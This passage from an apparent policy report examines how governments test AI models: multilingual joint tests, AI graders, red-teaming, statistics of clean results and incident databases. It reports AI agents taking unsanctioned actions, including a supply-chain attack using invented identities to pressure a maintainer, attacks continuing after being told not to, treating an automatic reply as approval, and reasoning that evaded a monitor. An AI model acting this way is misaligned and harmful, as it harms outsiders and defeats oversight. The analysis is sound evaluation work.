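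The AI grader agreed with people on whether an answer was acceptable in 90 per cent of cases for the first model and 95 per cent for the second. But it missed half of the first model's unsafe answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. If the institute had used only the AI grader, it would have reported that about 90 per cent of the first model's answers were acceptable, when people accepted only 80 per cent. The Japanese team considered the AI grader promising as a screening tool. Its rejections were trustworthy, but it missed so many unsafe answers that people would still have to check every answer it accepted.

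The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The AI grader often accepted the warning as sufficient.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. The Korean institute had four reviewers, who often disagreed, and one of them sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Only one person graded the Telugu answers. The graders could also see which model had written an answer and what the AI grader had decided, which may have increased agreement between the human and AI graders.

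### AI agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Some tasks told the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent would read, or left out details the agent needed to complete them safely. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody lost money or data.

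Human graders passed an average of 46 per cent of one agent's attempts and 23 per cent of the other's. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but a failed attempt was not necessarily dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and a ministry would need separate figures for the two.

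The stronger agent did better in English than in the other languages, but the weaker one did not. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across types of risk. They ran each task only once per language and agent, and a difference of two percentage points corresponds to about three tasks.

This time the institutes used two AI graders and kept their verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders filled in. Disagreement with the human graders ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for one AI grader and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. It was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Much of the increase is probably because agents' actions are harder to judge than single answers. Some of it may be because the human graders no longer had the AI verdicts in front of them. The AI graders were again mostly too lenient, although both were stricter than the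 human graders in Mandarin.

The cybersecurity part came closer to repeating the same experiment in several laboratories. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same two sets of hacking puzzles. They first used a common set-up, and then each institute changed some settings while keeping the others fixed. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In the baseline runs for comparing instructions, the models' success rates were 67.5 and 56.5 per cent on the easier set, and 10.5 and 8.2 per cent on the harder one. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Making the output more random reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.

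The institutes also read the records of the runs and found faults in the tests themselves. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the test environment prevented an agent from downloading a file that opened normally in a web browser. If three institutes had only run the faulty puzzles and compared scores, they would probably have agreed that the models could not solve them. Sharing the full records of each run is therefore as important as repeating the test.

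### What the joint tests leave out

Membership in the network is voluntary, and neither China nor India belongs. Australia's institute graded the Mandarin answers in the second exercise, and the institutes tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian partner. Graders living abroad may speak Hindi or Telugu fluently but not know which frauds are common in Hyderabad or what Indian law allows.

Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The institutes did not need a developer's permission to test these models, and another country could repeat the work. But many frontier models are available only through their developers, who could let some governments take part in a joint test and refuse others.

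The institutes also withheld information from readers. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language test but do not say which achieved which score, and the models in the agent test are anonymous. This probably makes cooperation easier, but it prevents a health ministry from using the results to choose a model.

The institutes tested AI agents' hacking skills with public puzzles, which other countries can check but which may have been in the models' training data. France contributed an internal cybersecurity test to the second exercise, so the members can share some tests that are not public.

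### Who can run a test

A country can contribute to a joint test without being able to repeat it. Kenya, the network's only African member, graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third, its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which brought risks from its own region into the test. But Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

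They did not find one for Canada either, so national income alone does not explain who runs the models. The reports do not show whether the two countries chose this role or lacked the means for another, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Either way, if a developer updates its model, a Kenyan ministry has no published evidence that Kenya's institute could rerun the Kiswahili test without help.

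Adan and colleagues want every participant to have its own access to the models and computers, under written terms that last several years. They also want each participant to lead testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and to be free to publish separately and reuse the tests. They want institutes to check AI graders in every language before relying on them. Checking the graders seems the most urgent of these proposals, because they were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the grading.

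Lack of money is one obstacle, and dependence on companies for access to their models is another. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of high-end processor time for a study of speech recognition in two African languages. Researchers at South African universities tested how well models recognise sentiment in five languages, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both teams controlled their work from start to finish, but neither was testing the safeguards of a frontier model. The African research community Masakhane tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. It used the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI, and either company could have ended its access.

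## Red-teaming for governments

In the joint tests, the institutes gave every model the same prompts, so they could count failures and compare languages. Someone who wants a model's help with fraud instead rewords the request after each refusal. Red-teamers do the same, so governments cannot interpret their findings in the same way as scores from a fixed set of prompts.

### What a success proves

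Suppose a ministry wants to let citizens ask a chatbot about their benefits. Testers put 1,000 typical questions to it, and five of the answers reveal another person's data, so the failure rate for such questions is about 0.5 per cent. A red-teamer then spends two days on the same chatbot and gets it to release a whole case file on the 200th attempt. That is also a rate of 0.5 per cent, but it cannot be used to estimate how many citizens will see somebody else's file, because the red-teamer based each attempt on the previous ones, and an ordinary citizen would probably never type the last of them. The 199 refusals are not reassuring either, because the red-teamer and anybody who learns of the successful request can now repeat it.

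The successful attack proves that this version of the chatbot can release a case file. The ministry can remove the chatbot's access to the files without knowing how often such attacks succeed.

Red-teamers can also report how much effort a success took. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British science ministry (DSIT), summarises two years of work by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's red-teamers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly 40 times as long. They also found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

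The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than the number of successful attacks, but it applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so an estimate in human hours may not stay valid for long.

### Experts, contractors and the public

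Red-teamers in government institutes can often work with versions of a model that the public never sees. AISI has tested models before release, with the developers' filters switched off and with access to the models' full chain of thought. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

Developers also bring in outside firms, which can start earlier and test more often than a government can. The developer usually decides what such a firm may examine and publish. If several tests come from one firm, a single mistake can affect all of them. Anthropic found that four cases in which its models broke into real systems came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

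Large public exercises bring in people that institutes and contractors are unlikely to employ. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran one in late 2024 with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages, and found stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality, some of them in answers to ordinary questions.

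A participant from Vietnam can recognise an insult that an engineer in London would miss. But the number of successful attempts to elicit bias in each language is a poor measure of where models are more biased, because a language with twice as many participants would probably have more successes even if the models were equally biased in both. Volunteers also usually work with a model for hours rather than weeks, and organisers can hardly give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

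### How a finding reaches a government

A red-team exercise begins with an agreement on scope. If a government team and a developer agree to examine hacking and biological weapons, the team will probably not discover that the model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. A health ministry that later reads "no severe findings" needs to know that the team did not test for this.

The developer then gives the red-teamers access. Red-teamers who have only the public product may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. If the developer turns the filters off, they learn what the model would do but not what customers would experience.

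The red team grades its findings by severity so that the developer knows what to fix first, but the grade does not show who would be harmed. For example, a stereotype that British graders call minor could lead to violence in a country with recent ethnic conflict.

Next, the team tells the developer about the flaw in private and allows time for a repair. Meanwhile, other governments continue to use the system without knowing about the flaw. The team should then retest the system, including with new variants of the attack, because a developer can block one exact request without repairing the weakness behind it. The result applies only to the version the team retested.

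Finally, the team publishes a summary that leaves out the details that would help attackers. Those details include much of what another country's experts would need to check the finding, and other people can introduce further errors when they retell it.

AISI's last major test of 2026 went through this final stage quickly. It concerned a capability rather than a flaw in a safeguard, but the result reached the public by a similar route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished. At the same time, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, urged them to remove unnecessary internet access and deal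 with vulnerabilities within hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new and warned that the result did not prove that AI could break into any well-defended organisation.

Such warnings matter because the test differed from a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching the network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other gaps, including the lack of real users and of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported this error prominently, but it also called the network "small, weakly defended", which is how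 AISI had described the easier 32-step network it used in April. An official who read only this article could have underestimated the result.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with access to the real internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

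According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others build into their own products. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides on changes, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

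| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These figures come from one unusual exercise and are not estimates of how often the models attack people. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. That agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. Because one run could affect later ones, confidence intervals that assume independent runs do not apply.

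AISI's own choices contributed to the outcome. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but, as OpenAI pointed out, did not tell them which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI also had no monitoring designed for the test, but its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

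The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The set-up explains why nothing stopped them, but it explains less well why an agent tried to deceive a stranger without being told to, or why some agents overstepped their limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so in the OECD's terms the event was closer to a hazard than to an incident, although AISI called it a security incident.

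In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They simulated the situation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With more of this evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

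Six of the seven models in the follow-up often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. An official who interviews a model about its rules therefore learns little about how it will behave as an agent.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI could not responsibly repeat the July runs on the real internet, so when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, it used other language models to simulate the outside world. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a hacking challenge and seems to have internet access. AISI ran each scenario five times, again with the cyber classifiers off.

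Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the last stage of an attack, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent had finished an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

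AISI had the scenarios written to provoke this behaviour, so they were not a sample of ordinary work. It singled out ten because they had provoked the behaviour most often in early tests. In those ten, GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs. If all 500 planned runs took place, leaving out the ten would lower the overall rate only to about 27 per cent, but the other 90 scenarios were also written to provoke the behaviour.

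When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the ten scenarios saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions therefore help and take little effort, but an 8 per cent failure rate would still be unacceptable for an agent with access to real systems. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. A government that relies on human approval as a safeguard should therefore make sure that a person answers the requests.

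GPT-6 Astra often noticed that parts of its surroundings were artificial and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack, so it might behave better towards real people. It also found faults that did not exist. In one run it counted 63 characters in a string of 64 and took the supposedly missing character as a sign of a simulation. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may explain part of the increase since GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could not measure how much.

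OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same two models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its checks flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but both findings may be correct, because a model can behave better on everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem. OpenAI's tasks are more relevant to a ministry that wants help with its payroll software, and AISI's scenarios to one that wants an agent to search its networks for weaknesses.

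### Tests without the developers' filters

The filters were off in both AISI exercises, so the results show how the models behaved without a protection that is built into the products ordinary customers use. Souly and colleagues expect that OpenAI's filters would have blocked much of what GPT-6 Astra attempted. It would therefore be wrong to tell the public that the released product attacks strangers in 29 per cent of difficult tasks. The test also does not show how many attacks the filters would have missed, because AISI did not repeat it with the filters on.

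A filter that stopped nine attacks in ten would reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate in these scenarios from 29.2 to about 2.9 per cent only if it worked equally well on all attacks. The most dangerous attacks may also be the hardest to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier case, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified. A model that mistakenly believes its target is simulated could therefore be both more likely to attack and less likely to be flagged.

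Results from tests without filters still matter to governments, because developers and their partners sometimes run models with fewer restrictions than customers face. All of AISI's July runs took place in such a setting. Criminals may also get past a filter, as AISI's red-teamers did. Governments need separate, clearly labelled results for the model, its filters and the complete product.

### What a clean result rules out

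A red team that finds nothing has still learned something, and under simple conditions one can calculate how much. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls as *p* rises. The largest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

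After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If citizens asked a chatbot 100,000 questions of the kind tested every day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to the five models with clean records in AISI's July runs. They shared 44 runs, or about nine each if AISI divided them equally. The shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28 per cent for each model. This is higher than the 21 per cent that AISI observed for Mythos 5, so even if the runs had been independent, the clean records would not have shown that any one of these models was safer than Mythos 5. By the same method, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that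 network.

This rule assumes that trials are random and independent, but an attacker who adapts uses each refusal to decide what to try next. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards, testers who try 300 phrasings at random will miss it 99.7 per cent of the time and report a failure rate below 1 per cent, which is correct for random phrasings. But an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it a thousand times or sell it, so the testers' 1 per cent is not an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

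Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the follow-up that never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected a test. If so, even thousands of clean trials would mainly show how the model behaves when it suspects one.

When a red team finds no problems, the number of attempts it made is less informative than who searched, for how long and with what access. Knowing that six specialists found no way past the safeguards in 200 hours gives a ministry some idea of the effort an attacker would need, although a longer search might still have found one.

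### Protection for outsiders, and what they may publish

Many flaws are found only by people outside the company. A nurse in Asmara may notice a dangerous answer in Tigrinya, a language the company's red-teamers may not read. But companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who investigates further may lose their account or face a legal threat. Fearing this, researchers may keep quiet, or publish all the details at once without telling the company.

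Developers could promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, do not harm others and report their findings privately. Governments could write the same protection into law. This protection needs clear limits, because criminals could also claim to be researchers. Rules against touching real people's data or accounts would help to distinguish researchers from criminals, and AISI's experience in July suggests that professional testers need such rules too.

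Companies have reason to share reports with each other because their models are similar, and a trick that works on one may work on several. A researcher who informs only one developer could leave the other developers' customers exposed. Cybersecurity experts have long dealt with this problem by telling the affected suppliers in private, agreeing on a deadline for repairs and then publishing. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC explored how far this practice suits AI safeguards. It is an imperfect fit because a single update can often repair a software bug, while a blocked request may still work in a slightly different form. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

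Tests of AI models also reveal flaws in other people's products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile systems. The makers of that software and the governments that use it need to be warned as much as OpenAI does.

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, especially when the description is detailed enough to copy and the repair is incomplete. This is a good reason to withhold working details but a weaker reason to conceal that the flaw exists, because attackers also look for flaws, and customers cannot protect themselves against a danger they do not know about. A public notice can name the affected versions, the possible harm and the state of the repair without explaining how anyone got past the safeguard.

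After the July runs and before publishing its report, AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI and Anthropic later agreed that a few researchers from both organisations could study the complete records, while a larger group received versions without sensitive information. AISI was also giving the records to METR for an independent review. Anthropic published its own analysis, so governments elsewhere can compare two accounts of the same event.

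## Databases of AI incidents

Testers cannot try everything that people will later do with a product. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that nobody can reliably predict most of the worrying incidents before deployment (Business Standard, 2026). Governments therefore need to know what goes wrong after deployment, and they rely largely on databases compiled from the news to find out.

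MIT's tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a separate count of incidents.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | World news, collected automatically | Submissions from the public, mostly news articles | AI Incident Database |
| Who decides what belongs | Language models | Human editors | The AI Incident Database's editors |
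| Who classifies the cases | Language models | Mostly editors | Language models |
| Size | 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | 1,600 incidents |

### From a news article to an entry

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. Language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary of each event and then from the individual articles. If most of the articles describe only a possible harm, the event counts as a hazard even if the summary suggested an incident.

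Another model writes a title, a summary and tags from three articles by leading outlets. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the number of new entries per day at about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The AI Incident Database depends much more on people. Volunteers send in articles, court documents and social media posts, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. The interests and languages of a fairly small group therefore strongly influence what the database contains.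 The editors also count near misses, which the OECD would call hazards, as incidents.

MIT researchers use language models to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), each kind of harm gets separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity. Each incident therefore has 30 severity ratings, all based on the same few articles.

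### The monitor's entry on Hugging Face

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* is the monitor's entry on the attack of July 2026. According to its machine-written summary, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not notice for days, and the FBI became involved. The entry also gives a model-generated reason for classifying the event as an incident, which is that the agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use" directly caused actual harm to property and disruption. It is also tagged with economic and reputational harm, and businesses are listed as the affected group.

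An official can learn from this entry that the attack happened, when it happened and who was harmed. The entry does not give the exact model, the financial damage, the agent's instructions or the reason it attacked. It also omits the number of similar tests that ended without trouble, so nobody can calculate from it how often such tests go wrong. A language model chose the label "malfunction" by interpreting press articles, and no engineer has confirmed it for the monitor. The OECD warns that it does not verify the information.

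The OECD's summary mentions one agent, but METR's investigation in August found that about 700 had joined the attack. The OECD's models write each summary when they add an entry, so an early mistake can remain in the summary long after investigators have corrected it.

Later coverage of an event can also create new entries. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it will probably treat later articles as a separate event. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. When the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response, the monitor listed an incident under 10 November, so a chart of entries by date will show a breach in November.

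The labels are also debatable. One entry's summary describes hackers in Hyderabad using AI agents to commit significant financial fraud, but the monitor labels the event a hazard and explains that no harm had occurred. It also labels as hazards a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. These entries may fit a broad reading of the definition, but they mean that the monitor's total of 18,935 includes forecasts and lobbying as well as thefts and attacks.

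### What a count can show

The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, however many people it affected, so its total does not measure the number of victims. Incident 1477 is about scammers who reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to obtain money from a couple in Florida. Incident 1585 is about Discord, a messaging service whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

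Duplicates can also exaggerate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed repeated entries and articles about chatbots in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Even a count without duplicates does not show whether a product has become more dangerous, because more people may be using it. If newspapers report 100 harmful answers from a chatbot in a year when people use it 10 million times, there are 10 reports per million uses. If reports double to 200 the next year but use triples to 30 million, the rate falls by a third, to about 6.7 reports per million uses.

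The fall in the reported rate is good news only if newspapers covered the same share of cases in both years. If they reported one harmful answer in ten in the first year, but lost interest and reported only one in twenty in the second, the true number rose from 1,000 to 4,000, and the true rate rose by a third, from 100 to about 133 per million uses.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many chatbot conversations actually concern self-harm and how many of those get a bad response. They combined OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and how often the models respond badly. By this estimate, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025, and bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million,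 so the share of bad responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on OpenAI's own data and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave the same way. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they gave only a 59 per cent probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling. Even this rough estimate is more useful than the raw count, because it separates changes in harm per use from changes in the amount of use. It also shows that a product can become safer per conversation while the total number of people it harms rises.

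The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. Because this share is measured against news coverage and not against how much AI is used, it can fall without AI becoming safer. More articles about AI stock prices, for example, would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The same problem affects the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If journalists write much more about deepfakes, the share for privacy can fall even while privacy violations increase.

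Recent months can also look safer than they were because reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the delays in past reports to estimate how many recent events are still missing. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they count infections during an outbreak.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Analysts can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

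In another invented example, one database holds 200 incidents, another holds 150, and 60 are in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. Together the databases hold 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This is false if both draw on the same newspapers, because a widely reported incident will probably enter both and one that no journalist hears about cannot enter either. If there were 2,000 incidents and only 500 reached a newspaper, the databases could still produce these numbers. The estimate of 500 would then be the number of incidents reported in the press, which is a quarter of the true total.

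Missed matches have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If analysts miss 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the titles differ, they count an overlap of 40 and estimate a total of 750 incidents.

AI incident databases overlap only partly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection. Removing duplicates and entries without actual harm left 9,001 incidents since 2016. More than two thirds of these, 6,129, came only from the OECD's monitor. A government that consults only the AI Incident Database therefore misses many events that journalists have already reported.

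### Whose harms enter the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If, hypothetically, half of the cases that reached each of these six stages passed it, one case in 64 would enter the database.

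Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded in incident databases. If a chatbot insults an American student, the student can post a screenshot within minutes. But when a credit-scoring model penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English, the applicants may never learn that software turned them down.

The bias by country is large. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) attributes 46.9 per cent of AIAAIC's incidents to the United States, 6.5 per cent to the United Kingdom and 5.9 per cent to China. American companies build many of the systems, but China has over three times as many internet users as the United States, so the gap probably also reflects who searches for incidents and in which languages.

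A single editor's search can change where AI harm appears to occur. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos had led him to search Kosovo's local media and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. His search suggests that other small countries would also have many more entries if someone looked.

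The database's growth is equally hard to interpret. The batch of incident numbers that ended in July was 37 per cent larger than the 108 added in the three months to January. But many of the newer entries concerned older events, such as Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023.

Company disclosures do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk at all. The filings covered the risk type in 67 per cent of system failures but in only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the information that voters rely on. This is not necessarily illegal, because the risks companies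 have to disclose are those that matter to investors. But a government that relied on these filings would learn mainly about harms that cost companies money.

### Classification and missing causes

Officials often want to know which incidents were the most serious, but experts disagree. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

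The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users that its software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is a low standard for severity. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight language models in the pilot initially agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until one model met that standard on every classification, but they used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and check the result. They plan a larger study with separate incidents. Until it is complete, the tracker's severity ratings are too uncertain to set a government's priorities.

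Other classifications are more reliable. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to identify, among other things, the type of risk and the companies responsible, and it scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. A second model agreed with the first almost as well on the type of risk, but less well on which organisation had deployed the system. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal.

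People also agree more easily on what happened in an incident than on why. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and two coders independently classified 150 cases. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed.

The remedy for an incident depends on its cause. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the model may have made an error, the hospital may have given it an outdated drug list, or a nurse may have typed the wrong weight. To find out, investigators need the exact version of the model, its instructions and a record of the conversation. Journalists rarely have these, and databases built from their articles cannot supply them. At the summit in New Delhi, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said of current monitoring, "At this moment,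 we don't have any notion of causality," and called for a process that runs from detection and analysis to reporting and feedback.

### What drug regulators do with similar data

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports since the 1960s, when thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, turned out to have caused severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any harm they suspect a medicine has caused without having to prove the link, because a regulator who waited for proof would learn of a dangerous drug too late.

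To measure how many suspected drug reactions go unreported, researchers search medical records or monitor patients closely to find as many reactions as possible, then check how many had been reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. There is no comparable figure for AI. A government could obtain one for a single setting, for example by examining every conversation with a clinic's chatbot for a month and counting how many of the harmful answers staff had reported.

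Regulators also look for combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear in the reports more often than expected. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)],

where *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, *b* is the number of other reports about the drug, and *c* and *d* are the same two figures for all other drugs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, which is 5 per cent, compared with 500 of 50,000 reports about other drugs, which is 1 per cent. The ratio is 5. One would have expected about 4 reports of liver damage for the new drug, and there were 20. A widely used rule calls for a closer look when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

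This method does not require the number of patients who took the drug. It also tolerates under-reporting, as long as people under-report liver damage about as much for the new drug as for others. Publicity can make reporting uneven. After a television programme about the new drug and liver damage, doctors may report every suspected case, which raises the ratio even though the drug has not changed.

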